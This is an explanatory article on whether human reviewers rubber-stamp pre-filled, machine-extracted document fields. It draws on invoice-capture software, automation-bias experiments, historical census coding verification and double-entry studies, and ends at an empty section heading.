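# Rubber-stamping by human reviewers of pre-filled document data

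## How review of pre-filled fields works and what would show that it fails

Document-extraction software reads a scanned or emailed page and copies its data into the matching fields of a form. From an invoice, for example, it takes the supplier's name, the total and the due date. The software makes mistakes, so many organizations have a person check these pre-filled fields and confirm or correct each proposed value before the data is used. The documents waiting for this check make up a review queue. Accounts departments work this way, and so do some statistical agencies and clinical researchers, though in those two settings the first value sometimes comes from a colleague instead of a machine.

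Rubber-stamping means approving whatever is on the screen without checking it. This is hard to detect by watching reviewers work, because someone who approves 98 out of 100 fields may have stopped reading, or may be checking software that gets 98 of them right.

### One invoice, entered two ways

Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution workspace* describes how a company using Microsoft's invoice software would process an invoice from, for example, a plumber. A recognition model reads the page and fills in the fields, and a set of rules then adds what the page does not state, such as the plumber's vendor account in the company's books. A clerk opens a screen that shows the scan beside the filled form. Clicking a symbol next to a field highlights where on the scan the value came from. The clerk selects Start review, edits whatever looks wrong and selects Complete review. Transfer then sends the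 invoice to the accounting system. If the automatic checks raise no error, a clerk can complete these steps without looking at the scan.

Some invoices never reach the clerk. Microsoft's *Invoice capture FAQ* lists a setting that sends a person every invoice, only those with errors or warnings, or only those with errors. Some of the warnings depend on a confidence score, the software's estimate of how likely it is to have read a value correctly. According to MuleSoft's *Reviewing Processed Documents*, the manual for a similar product, a document joins the review queue if any visible field scores below a set threshold or a required field is missing. The low-scoring fields appear in yellow. The reviewer is supposed to check all the values and then click Submit This Page, which confirms every field at once, whether or not it was yellow.

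Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post by a computer scientist who works with an invoice-software firm, recommends that the software predict every field and that clerks approve the predictions, using confidence scores to decide where to look closely. The post acknowledges that a model's scores can be accurate on average, so that values scored at 90% are right nine times in ten, and still be misleading for a particular invoice. If a wrong value has a high score, the clerk sees it without any color marking it as doubtful.

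Some errors are easy to notice even without the color. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Recognition to Reasoning* that models trained on receipts in the standard way often produce line items that do not sum to the total. A clerk who adds up the lines can tell that something is wrong. Models also have trouble with long codes, where a wrong digit is about as hard to spot by eye as any error on the page. In the invoice benchmark *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), models extracted the bank account number much less accurately than other fields on one set of clean invoices.

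A clerk who is given the same invoice with an empty form has to find the invoice number on the page, read it and type it. Some products allow this. According to UiPath's *Validation Station*, the company's review screen opens in "full manual processing mode" when no extraction results have been supplied. Typing can introduce errors such as transposed digits, but the clerk can't complete a field without first looking for its value. Survey statisticians call it dependent verification when the checker sees the first value, and independent verification when a second worker produces the value afresh for comparison.

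### Four outcomes and the error that remains

A pre-filled value is right or wrong, and the reviewer changes it or leaves it, which gives four outcomes. The table shows how many of 10,000 fields have each outcome, assuming that the machine gets 2% of fields wrong and that the reviewer notices 80% of the wrong values and wrongly changes one in a thousand correct ones.

| | Reviewer changes the value | Reviewer leaves the value |
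|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong (200 fields) | Error caught: 160 | Confirmed error: 40 |
| Machine right (9,800 fields) | Wrong change: about 10 | Correct value kept: about 9,790 |

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses "undercorrection" for confirmed errors and "overcorrection" for wrong changes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper without data, also counts the cases that a reviewer escalates to someone else for a decision.

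The errors left after review are the confirmed errors plus the wrong changes. Write e for the machine's error rate, c for the catch rate (the share of wrong values that the reviewer notices) and f for the share of correct values that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then

r = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

With the numbers in the table, r = 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.001, which is just under 0.5%, or about 50 wrong fields in 10,000. The values of c and f are only illustrative, but the 2% for e is roughly realistic for a model from a few years ago. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) reports a best F1 score of 97.61% on synthetic Spanish invoices, achieved by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values that the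 model finds, so it is not exactly 1 − e.

The formula holds only if reviewers replace every caught error with the right value, which they presumably don't. If one correction in ten is wrong, 16 of the 160 corrected fields are still wrong, and r rises to about 0.66%.

The software's own records are not enough to measure c, because the reviewer changes nothing both when confirming an error and when keeping a correct value. The records do show the number of changes, about 170 in the example. But a machine that gets 8% of fields wrong, paired with a reviewer who catches only 20% of the errors, would also produce about 170 changes, and it would leave some 650 wrong fields instead of 50. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to know the true values, either by establishing them independently for a sample of documents or by planting seeded errors, which are known mistakes mixed in with the real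 items.

Uncorrected errors matter more when the software learns from its reviewers. The Northeastern post describes a firm that retrains its models daily on customers' corrections. If nobody corrects an error, this retraining gives the model no signal to stop making it.

A low r alone does not justify the reviewer's time. In Lonkar's derivation, reviewing a field is worth the cost only if the chance that the machine's value is wrong exceeds the chance that the value is still wrong after review, plus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If the chance of error after review is 0.5%, a review costs 50 cents and an error costs $100, only fields with more than a 1% chance of being wrong are worth reviewing. If a reviewer confirms everything, the chance of error is the same before and after review, so review is never worth the cost.

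### Three questions with three different comparisons

The question "Does human review work?" can have three meanings, and the answers can differ for the same reviewers on the same documents.

One question is whether review improves on the machine alone, that is, whether r is smaller than e. Answering it requires the machine's output before review, the same output after review, and the true values, but no second group of people. In the example, review reduces 200 errors to 50. But review helps only if the reviewer corrects more values than they spoil, and a very accurate machine leaves few errors to correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same reviewer would fix 8 of 10 errors and introduce about 10 new ones. Even this calculation favors review, because it assumes the reviewer still catches 80% of errors when errors are rare.

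Whether review is more accurate than typing from scratch depends on how r compares with k, the error rate of people who type the same documents into empty fields. Testing this requires two groups, ideally randomly assigned, and a count of all errors in both.

The broadest source for k is *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed the data once, 0.29% of fields were wrong, or 29 in 10,000. The reviewers in the example leave 50 in 10,000 wrong, and would have to catch just over 90% of the machine's errors to match single typing.

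I would not lean hard on the 0.29%, though.

 

The single-entry results ranged from 4 to 650 errors per 10,000 fields, and at the upper end even the unreviewed machine would do better than the typists. Error rates also depend on the task, and the pooled rate was 6.57% where people had to search medical records for the values. Keying an invoice involves some searching of that kind, so its true k may well be above 0.29%.

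Comparing the overall error rates of reviewers and typists doesn't show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. Reviewers could make fewer errors overall while still approving errors that no typist would make. They could also make more errors than typists because the machine's errors fall on smudged digits that nobody can read. Rubber-stamping means confirming wrong values in fields the reviewers would have keyed correctly. To test for it directly, a researcher takes only the fields the machine got wrong, shows them to one group with the wrong values filled in and to a comparable group empty, and counts how many each group gets wrong.

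Suppose reviewers confirm 40 of the 200 wrong values in the example. Pre-filling accounts for a net 10 errors if typists facing the same 200 fields get 30 wrong, and for 39 if they get only 1 wrong. The general keying rate k cannot replace this comparison, because the fields a machine misreads are probably harder than average for people as well.

### Automation bias

The usual explanation for such extra errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did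 not flag it, as when a clerk skips a wrong field that isn't yellow. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong output, as when a clerk confirms a wrong total. Both can happen at once on a review screen, when a clerk confirms a wrong value that has no warning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people follow bad advice from automated systems either because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own. A clerk might confirm a wrong 1 in a pre-filled field without looking at the scan, or might see a 7 in the scan and still trust the 1. But a confirmed error doesn't prove automation bias, because a clerk can also confirm a wrong value after honestly misreading a bad scan.

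An early experiment shows why reviewers' overall performance and their performance when the machine fails should be measured separately. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, and the others worked without it. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and the instruments could not. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, averaging 88.67 compared with 83.68.

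The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Skitka had no comparable figure for students working without the aid, because they received no false instructions. Document studies can make this comparison by testing the same field both pre-filled with a wrong value and left empty.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail. On two of the three outcomes studied, the algorithm alone made more mistakes than the judge who saw its recommendations, but seeing them made the judge no more accurate than deciding without them. Accuracy is usually harder to measure for bail decisions than for invoices, because researchers cannot observe what a person given cash bail would have done if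 released without it, while the correct invoice total is usually on the page.

Large effects can be hard to interpret when a study doesn't also test reviewers unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every mammogram carried a suggestion, these gaps combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Automation bias is a natural explanation for the drops, but nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

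*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the comparison needed to test the charge of rubber-stamping. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. In about 7% of all assisted evaluations, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI estimate. Performance improved overall, as it had in Skitka's experiment.

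The 7% is a share of all assisted evaluations, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among its wrong estimates must be higher. The 7% also includes some changes that the AI didn't cause. Pathologists' estimates vary a good deal in this task, and an expert whose first estimate was 27% might say 23% two weeks later without the AI. A second unaided round would have measured how often that happens, and subtracting that rate would leave the part that the AI's suggestion could explain.

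## Clerks checking visible codes at US statistical agencies

Census forms, death certificates and hospital records contain written answers that someone must code, or turn into numbers, before a computer can tabulate them. A coder who reads "bus driver" on a census form looks up the occupation in a long list and writes down its number. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the federal agency that compiles health and death statistics, had clerks code the answers and other clerks check the codes. A checker who could see the first clerk's code was in much the same position as an invoice clerk reviewing a pre-filled field.

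### How many wrong codes the checkers let through

The agencies distinguished dependent verification, in which the checker sees the first code, from independent verification because seeing that code affected the checker's judgment. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris, 1984) summarized several studies at NCHS and the Census Bureau, which found that dependent verifiers tended to agree with the first coder. In some cases they accepted as many as 70% of the incorrect codes, but they almost never changed a correct code to an incorrect one.

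In the formula for the error rate after review, c was therefore sometimes as low as 0.3, and f was close to zero. Even the worst of these checks removed about 30% of the errors and changed almost no correct codes. The rarity of wrong changes doesn't show that the clerks were careful, since a clerk who approves everything makes no wrong changes either. The 70% figure is the top of a range, not a typical rate, and Harris doesn't say what kind of code produced it.

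Sweden's statistical agency used a lower figure, assuming as a rule of thumb that a dependent verifier leaves 50% of wrong codes unchanged (Lyberg 1986, *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*). The agency had more or less taken dependent verification for granted until it learned of the US Census Bureau's results, and in 1967 it ran its own test. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms from the 1965 Swedish census. The code that at least two of them chose counted as correct, and an expert decided when all three differed. The agency's statisticians then compared the correct codes with the first clerk's codes and with the codes on the forms after verification.

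One item was each person's relationship to the head of the household, which has a one-digit code. In one of the four samples, the first clerks made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and 9 remained after checking, a reduction of 53%. Industry, which has a three-digit code, was much harder. The first clerks made 80 errors in 548 cases, and 53 remained after checking, a reduction of 34%. Checking cost more than 20% as much as the original coding.

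Lyberg warns that the test probably made the checkers look worse than they were. On a hard item, a clerk could be marked wrong for choosing a code that one of the three skilled coders had also chosen. Those coders were not very consistent. In similar experiments, coders who saw the same forms again some weeks later sometimes changed more than 10% of their codes.

Lyberg concluded that the stronger clerks should code and the weaker ones should check, the reverse of the usual arrangement, but managers resisted. Suppose the stronger clerks get 10% of codes wrong, the weaker clerks get 20% wrong, and either group catches half of the errors when checking. The usual arrangement leaves 10% of codes wrong, while swapping the groups leaves 5%. By the same arithmetic, it is better to spend on improving extraction for pre-filled forms than on better reviewers, but only if reviewers still catch half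 of the errors when errors become rare.

All of this had precedents before the 1980s. Minton published *Inspection and Correction Error in Data Processing* in 1969, and both Harris and Lyberg cite it. Harris also lists a 1959 paper on estimating the true error rate "by Means of Controlled Errors", which presumably means seeded errors.

### How a bad batch passes

NCHS used acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, instead of having clerks check every record. A checker examined a sample from each batch, and the whole batch went back for recoding if the sample contained too many errors. A checker who missed errors could therefore let a bad batch pass, leaving mistakes in the unchecked records as well as in the sample.

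Harris works through a case in which a batch passes if the checker finds at most 7 errors in a sample of 90 records. If 14% of the codes in the batch are wrong, the sample contains 12.6 errors on average. The batch then passes with a probability of .053 if the checker finds every error, and .706 if the checker misses half of them.

To see where the second figure comes from, consider one record drawn at random. It is wrong with probability 0.14, and if it is wrong the checker notices with probability 0.5. The checker therefore records an error with probability 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07. For the purpose of passing or failing, the batch looks exactly like one with a 7% error rate inspected by a perfect checker. The number of recorded errors X follows a binomial distribution with 90 draws, so the probability of passing is

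P(X ≤ 7) = Σ C(90, k) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93⁹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 7, which is about .706

Replacing 0.07 and 0.93 with 0.14 and 0.86 gives .053, the probability that the batch would pass if the checker caught every error. The lenient checker records 6.3 errors on average, which is under the limit of 7, and the agency would record half the batch's true error rate. A checker who missed 70% of errors, the worst rate that Harris mentions, would record an error rate of 4.2% and pass the batch about 96% of the time.

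An error rate of 14% is realistic, since the Swedish clerks got 14.6% of industry codes wrong in the sample described above. Harris notes that the two checkers' pass rates are nearly the same when no more than 4% of codes are wrong, because almost every such batch passes anyway. The rates diverge when the coding gets worse, so an agency could run a lenient check for years without any sign of trouble and then fail to notice a bad month.

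### Coding the same record without seeing the first code

NCHS's remedy was to hide the first clerk's code from the clerks checking it. *Quality Control in the Hospital Discharge Survey* (Harris and Hoffman, 1975) describes this method, called three-way independent verification, as applied to records of hospital stays. One clerk coded a batch of about 1,000 records, and two others each coded the same 10% sample of it without seeing anyone else's codes. A computer then compared the three sets. If two clerks agreed, their code counted as correct and a third clerk who differed was charged with an error. If all three differed, each was charged with an error. The clerks took turns coding batches and samples, so "verifier" was a role for one assignment rather than a rank.

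When the first clerk had too many errors in the sample, another clerk recoded the whole batch, this time seeing the existing codes. NCHS used independent coding to measure quality and dependent checking to repair bad work. The repairs removed few errors. In 1973, when the sample was only 4%, the medical codes in 6 of 224 batches failed. Recoding them reduced the errors in the sampled codes from 676 to 623, out of about 21,000.

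The cost was modest because only a sample was coded again. If coding a batch costs C, two clerks coding a tenth of it add 0.2C, for a total of 1.2C. Rejected batches add to this. Harris and Hoffman write the full cost as

T = C × (1.20 + (1 − L)/L)

where L is the probability that a batch passes. When 6% of codes are wrong the total is about 1.26C, and at 10% it reaches 3.7C. The formula overstates the cost of bad batches, because it assumes that recoding removes no errors, and Harris and Hoffman expected it to remove at least half.

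A third coder is often unnecessary, because the majority is already settled if the first two agree. Two-way independent verification therefore uses a third coder only when the first two disagree. According to Lyberg, the Census Bureau used the three-way system in 1960 and the two-way system in 1970.

NCHS switched its three main medical coding operations to the two-way system in 1982, when it had to cut staff. It had already tested a scheme in which the checker stops as soon as the result is clear. In theory, this would have reduced the checking on one hospital batch from 500 codes to 61. But the scheme needed dependent verification to work efficiently, which Harris gives as the reason the agency looked for something else.

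The evidence for the switch came from *A methodological study of quality control procedures for mortality medical coding* (Harris and French, 1980), which examined how clerks coded causes of death. Harris reports that all three coders agreed on 90.3% of the codes, and that a two-way system would have needed a third person for only 6.7%. The code was right 98.5% of the time when all three agreed, and slightly less than 80% of the time when only two did. Overall, majority codes were right in about 97% of cases, and Harris expected the two-way system to do about as well.

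The switch and a smaller sample together cut the staff time spent on measuring quality by 75%. For causes of death, NCHS had accepted a batch if a sample of 900 records had at most 45 errors. It now accepted one if a sample of 90 had at most 7, the same plan as in Harris's example. A batch with 6% of its codes wrong had an 11% chance of passing under the old plan and an 83% chance under the new one. Harris thought this acceptable because the error rate had stayed at or below 3% for several years. The new plan would be slower to detect a decline in quality, as he acknowledged, and even slower with dependent checkers.

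### Errors that two people would make anyway

Two coders who work separately can still make the same mistake. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which the majority code was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, and describes how this can happen. One instruction assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis, and a later one changes 111 to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. If two coders stop reading at the first instruction, they will outvote a third who reads on, and the third coder's correct code will be counted as an error.

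The 50% and 70% figures include shared mistakes, which are wrong codes that the verifier would have chosen even without seeing them. Neither Harris nor Lyberg reports a test that gave the same wrong codes to both kinds of checker, but Harris's percentages allow a rough estimate.

If three equally good coders each code the same 10,000 causes of death, all three agree on a wrong code about 135 times. Exactly two agree on a wrong code about 185 times, and each pair accounts for a third of these, or about 60. The first coder and one independent checker would therefore write the same wrong code about 200 times. The first coder makes about 550 to 600 errors in all, including wrong codes that the other two outvote, so an independent checker would repeat roughly a third of the first coder's errors.

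If that holds for the work where dependent verifiers missed 70% of errors, they would have missed about half of those even with the first code hidden. At a miss rate of 50%, the share is about two thirds. The estimate mixes studies of different material, so I would trust only its rough size. It suggests that the raw miss rates overstate the effect of seeing the code, perhaps by a lot, but that the effect is still substantial.

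### Whether extracted fields are simple items or hard ones

Harris writes that the studies found dependent verification more effective for items that take no judgment, such as sex, age and place of birth. Medical coding, which takes long training, was much more accurate with independent verification. He gives no figures for the comparison, but the Swedish test had a similar result, with dependent checkers removing a larger share of errors on the easy item. Easy items also have fewer errors to begin with. In the 1973 hospital survey, Harris and Hoffman found errors in 0.20% of nonmedical codes and 3.20% of medical ones.

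*An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area*, by Cevis and Peregoy, describes practice at the Census Bureau's business surveys in the same period. They considered independent inspection more reliable, but most of the Bureau's inspections were dependent, often because independent inspection took more money and staff. When clerks assigned industry codes by hand, an inspector looked at each sampled code and judged whether it was right, even though the Swedish checkers had done so badly on industry. Independent checks were easier to organize where clerks worked at computer terminals. A second clerk processed a sample of the same businesses again, and the computer compared the two results overnight. For typed data, a second clerk retyped a sample of the forms.

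Most of the fields that software extracts from an invoice resemble Harris's simple items. The date and the total, for example, are printed on the page, and reading them takes no training. This supports showing the reviewer the machine's value, but only weakly, because the Swedish checkers still left 9 of 19 errors uncorrected on one of the simplest items in a census.

Other fields are closer to medical coding because they require judgment. A reviewer has to decide which expense category a repair belongs to, or which of two similarly named suppliers sent the bill, and can easily accept a plausible wrong answer on the screen. A bank account number fits neither group well, because checking it takes no judgment, but comparing twenty digits is much more work than seeing that a form says "female".

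The two-way system can be applied with little change to the fields that need judgment. The machine codes the field first, and a clerk fills in the same field without seeing the machine's answer. A second person looks only at the mismatches. Doing this for every document would use up most of the labor that extraction was supposed to save, but a 10% sample takes about a tenth of the labor of keying everything. Sampling measures the machine's errors but doesn't correct those in the other 90% of documents. The clerk and the machine may also share fewer mistakes than two clerks who learned from the same manual. If so, a match between them would be stronger evidence that the entry is correct than a match between two clerks was at NCHS.

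## Checking typed data by eye and by typing it again

Checking a long account number takes more patience than judgment, and psychology laboratories face the same chore when students type questionnaire answers into a spreadsheet. A group at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has run a series of experiments on the best way to find typing errors. The usual method is visual checking, in which a person compares the entries with the paper originals. The main alternative is double entry, in which someone types the data again and software flags the mismatches.

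### Visual checking compared with no checking

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to type data once, type it once and then check it by eye, or type it twice. Each student entered 30 sheets containing six types of data. Checking by eye left 2,958% more errors than typing the data twice, and was not significantly better than typing it once without checking.

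The percentage is so large because double entry left almost no errors. In 2009 the two researchers presented preliminary figures, apparently from the same experiment. Each sheet had an ID number, the respondent's sex and 40 questionnaire answers, which made 1,260 entries over the 30 sheets. Students left an average of 0.38 errors after double entry, 11.09 after visual checking and 11.97 after typing once. One more error per student in the double-entry group would have cut the ratio of visual-checking errors to double-entry errors from 29 to 8. The difference of about 11 errors per student, just under 1% of the entries, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

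If the groups typed equally well to begin with, visual checking removed only about 7% of the errors. But four of the visual checkers made more than a third of their group's errors. Each got at least 5% of their entries wrong, or 63 or more errors. With groups of 60 or 70 students, one or two extra careless typists could raise a group's average enough to hide a real benefit from checking. The students were also checking their own work. Someone who has just misread an answer may misread it the same way again, while the reviewer of a pre-filled field is seeing it for the first time.

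Eleven errors in 1,260 entries can be enough to distort a statistic. In Barchard and Pace's experiment, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Some values were off by more than .40. Other results are less sensitive to typing errors. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, found typing errors in every trial. Double entry reduced them but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on the classification of the drug's efficacy. Neither result is a good guide to invoices, where a wrong account number can misdirect a payment even if every other field is correct.

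### Errors planted in data already on the screen

The group's later experiments were closer to a review queue. The researchers typed the sheets in advance, changed some of the values, and told students to find and correct the errors. For some students, the experimenter read the values on the paper aloud while the student checked the entries on the screen.

*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, an early poster by Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), reports on 38 students who each checked 680 entries. On average, 0.47 entries were wrong after double entry, 1.14 after reading aloud and 12.42 after visual checking. These counts include any new errors that students introduced, so they correspond to r, the error rate after review. The poster omits the number of errors the researchers planted, so a catch rate can't be calculated. Only the difference between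 double entry and visual checking was statistically significant, and just seven students read aloud.

In *Double Entry*, Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015) give a much smaller figure from a 2013 paper by Barchard and Verenikina, which compared the same three methods. By their account, students who checked visually or read aloud left 20% more errors than those who used double entry. In their own experiment, 101 students each checked 20 sheets of 26 entries, and some used a new method, reading the paper aloud alone while checking the screen. Reading aloud alone left twice as many errors as double entry. Visual checking left 2.4 times as many, and reading aloud with a partner, which had done well with seven students, left 4.7 times as many.

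Double entry took 45% longer than visual checking, 34% longer than reading aloud alone and 60% longer than reading aloud with a partner. But when the partner's time is included, reading aloud in pairs took about 25% more labor than double entry by one person, and it left far more errors. An earlier poster had found double entry to be the fastest method, but Maxim and colleagues point out that only one of its participants had used it.

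The largest experiment in the series, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned 412 students to the same four methods. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the rest. Reading aloud alone beat visual checking for only one type of data. This time the researchers recommended either visual checking or reading aloud alone when double entry isn't possible. That is much milder than the advice in Johnson and colleagues' poster to stop using visual checking altogether.

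Estimates therefore range from visual checking leaving 20% more errors than double entry to leaving about thirty times as many. Any of these estimates would be hard to apply to another workplace. The ranking is more dependable, since double entry left the fewest errors every time.

### Why typing again catches more

Suppose a respondent circled 4 and the spreadsheet shows 5. To catch this, a visual checker has to find the answer on the paper, remember the 4, find the right cell on the screen and notice that the two differ. If the checker's attention lapses at any of these steps, the error stays in the data.

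Someone retyping the data starts with an empty cell and has to look at the paper to fill it. If they type 4 where the first entry was 5, the software highlights the mismatch, so they do not have to spot it themselves. They then go back to the paper to settle that one value. If they skip an answer, the blank cell will not match the first entry either.

People who check by eye also choose their own method. Smith-Spark, Katz and colleagues (2015) describe an eye-tracking study in which people checked labels against a specification sheet. Some read one piece of information at a time and looked for it on the label. Others memorized several pieces and checked them in a single pass, and some had no obvious system. These differences appeared among experienced operatives as well as students.

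Double entry makes a person read the source and leaves the comparison to software. Reading alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage. Students who read every value aloud by themselves also had to look at the paper, but they left twice as many errors as students who used double entry and did only slightly better than silent checkers. This suggests that the automatic comparison matters more. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these experiments had students retype the data and then compare the two versions by eye.

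### Errors that survive a second typing

Like independent coding, double entry cannot flag an error that both people make. If a handwritten 7 looks like a 1 and both typists enter 1, the entries match and the software accepts them. It also accepts matching entries when both typists accurately copy a mistake that was already on the paper.

Errors can also survive after the software has flagged a mismatch. Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper sheet. Sometimes this introduced a new error. A student who sees 4 in one entry and 5 in the other can clear the warning by changing either, without looking at the sheet. The researchers suggest that a different person could resolve the mismatches.

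In the earlier example, a machine gets 200 of 10,000 invoice fields wrong. Suppose a clerk retypes every field without seeing the machine's values, and that 180 of the errors are in clearly printed fields and 20 are in fields that are hard to read. The clerk will almost never repeat one of the 180, since that would take a slip in the same field that produced the same wrong value. In the 20 hard fields, the clerk might type the same wrong value as the machine half the time, which would leave 10 errors unflagged.

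The software flags the other 190 errors. It also flags about 28 fields that the machine read correctly and the clerk mistyped, assuming the pooled keying error rate of 0.29%. If the person who settles these 218 mismatches chooses a wrong value 5% of the time, another 11 errors remain. The total is 21 wrong fields, compared with about 50 for the reviewer in the earlier example. In symbols,

r = es + m[e(1 − s) + (1 − e)k]

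where e and k are the error rates of the machine and the clerk, as before, s is the share of the machine's errors that the clerk repeats and m is the share of mismatches settled wrongly. The values of s and m here (5% each) are guesses. With these guesses, about half of the remaining errors come from settling mismatches, so a clerk who clears the warnings carelessly could easily undo much of the benefit of typing again.

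### Paid operators and a kidney transplant registry

The best evidence from outside laboratory studies of students is *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method*, by Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003). They used 560 forms from Japan's registry of kidney transplants, which two operators had typed once, and found errors in 358 of 104,720 fields, or 0.34%. They then tested double entry and reading aloud, each with the original operator and with a different one. In the Japanese version of reading aloud, one person usually reads out the typed data while another follows along on the paper form.

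The table shows the share of the 358 errors that each arrangement caught, and the number that this leaves in every 10,000 fields.

| Method | Operator | Errors caught | Errors left per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Different | 88.3% | 4 |
| Double entry | Same | 69.0% | 11 |
| Reading aloud | Different | 59.5% | 14 |
| Reading aloud | Same | 39.9% | 21 |

Having a different operator check the data raised the catch rate by between 19 and 20 percentage points with either method. One likely reason is that people tend to repeat their own misreadings. Switching from reading aloud to double entry added about 29 points, so the method mattered more than the person. Operators who retyped their own work caught more errors than different operators did by reading aloud.

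Double entry took 74.8 hours in total and reading aloud took 57.9. In the extra 17 hours, double entry caught roughly 100 more errors with the same operator and another 100 with a different one. Each additional error therefore took about five minutes to catch if the hours cover both arrangements, or ten if they cover only one. That seems like little time to spend on a patient's transplant record or a supplier's bank details, but a lot for the description line on a small invoice.

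Kawado and colleagues' catch rates are useful here because the person reviewing a machine's entries is always a "different operator". If reviewers of pre-filled fields also caught 59.5% of errors, and the machine had a 2% error rate, they would approve about 81 errors in 10,000 fields. The 10 wrong changes assumed earlier would bring the total to about 91, roughly three times the pooled error rate for typing the data once. At that catch rate, the machine's error rate would have to fall to around 0.5% for its reviewed output to be as accurate as single typing.

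### Error rates across clinical studies

The clinical research papers that Garza and colleagues pooled show a smaller benefit from double entry than the Japanese test does. The pooled error rate was 0.14% with double entry (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.20%) and 0.29% with single entry (0.24% to 0.35%), a difference of about half. In these papers, double entry meant that two people typed independently and a third resolved the discrepancies, which was the stronger arrangement in the Japanese test. Based on that test, it should remove nearly nine tenths of the errors.

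But the two pooled rates come mostly from different studies, and only eight of the 93 papers had a comparison group. Research teams also count errors differently. Some allow a date to be off by a few days, for example, while others require an exact match. Garza and colleagues note that such choices can change an error rate by a factor of two or more, as large as the gap between the two methods. Teams that type data once may also rely more on automatic checks that reject impossible values.

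The ranges are perhaps more informative than the averages. Error rates ran from 4 to 33 per 10,000 fields with double entry but went as high as 650 with single entry, although the most accurate single-entry teams did as well as the most accurate double-entry teams. The preliminary figures from Las Vegas show a similar pattern. Nine students made serious errors, such as typing whole questionnaires in the wrong order or getting at least 5% of the entries wrong, and none of them had used double entry. An organization that cannot tell its careful clerks from its careless ones may value protection against very high error rates more than a small improvement in the average.

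Garza and colleagues had no pooled rate for checking by eye. They cite inspection error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% in other fields and conclude that checking by eye is probably less effective than automatic on-screen checks.

### Applying the results to machine errors

Most of the Las Vegas students had little experience. In the 2015 experiment, 59% had never worked in a research laboratory. Professionals might well check more carefully. But double entry also beat reading aloud among the Japanese operators, who were paid staff working on real medical forms. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* also describes double entry as superior whatever the clerk's skill.

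Students may have had some advantages over clerks. They knew that the researchers had planted errors, they had only 20 sheets to check in the later experiments, and an administrator stayed in the room. A clerk halfway through a long queue has less reason to expect an error in the next field. But invoice software can highlight where on the scan a value came from, while the students had to look back and forth between a screen and a sheet of paper. Highlighting might make visual checking faster and more accurate than it was in the laboratory.

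The double-entry software in Las Vegas also flagged values outside the allowed range, such as a 6 on a five-point scale, while visual checkers had to spot them unaided. This probably explains little of the difference between the two methods, because out-of-range values were rare. Apart from two students who typed questionnaires in the wrong order, the most error-prone students entered no more than three each. Most wrong entries were plausible, as an invoice total with a misread digit usually is.

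A more serious difference is the kind of error. The laboratory sheets had a separate numbered line for each answer, so it was usually clear where a value belonged. An invoice may have three dates and several amounts, and extraction software can read the order date correctly but put it in the due-date field. A reviewer who looks for that value on the scan will find it, and the highlight will lead straight to it. A clerk filling in an empty due-date field has to search for the due date itself. Retyping might therefore have a larger advantage for this kind of error than for the typing slips in these experiments, although none of them tested this.

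An office that types everything twice could halve its typing by replacing the first typist with the machine. For most invoices, though, the sensible compromise is probably to have the clerk type the account number and total into empty fields, and to show the machine's values for the rest.

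## Scanned forms and pre-filled fields tested against empty ones

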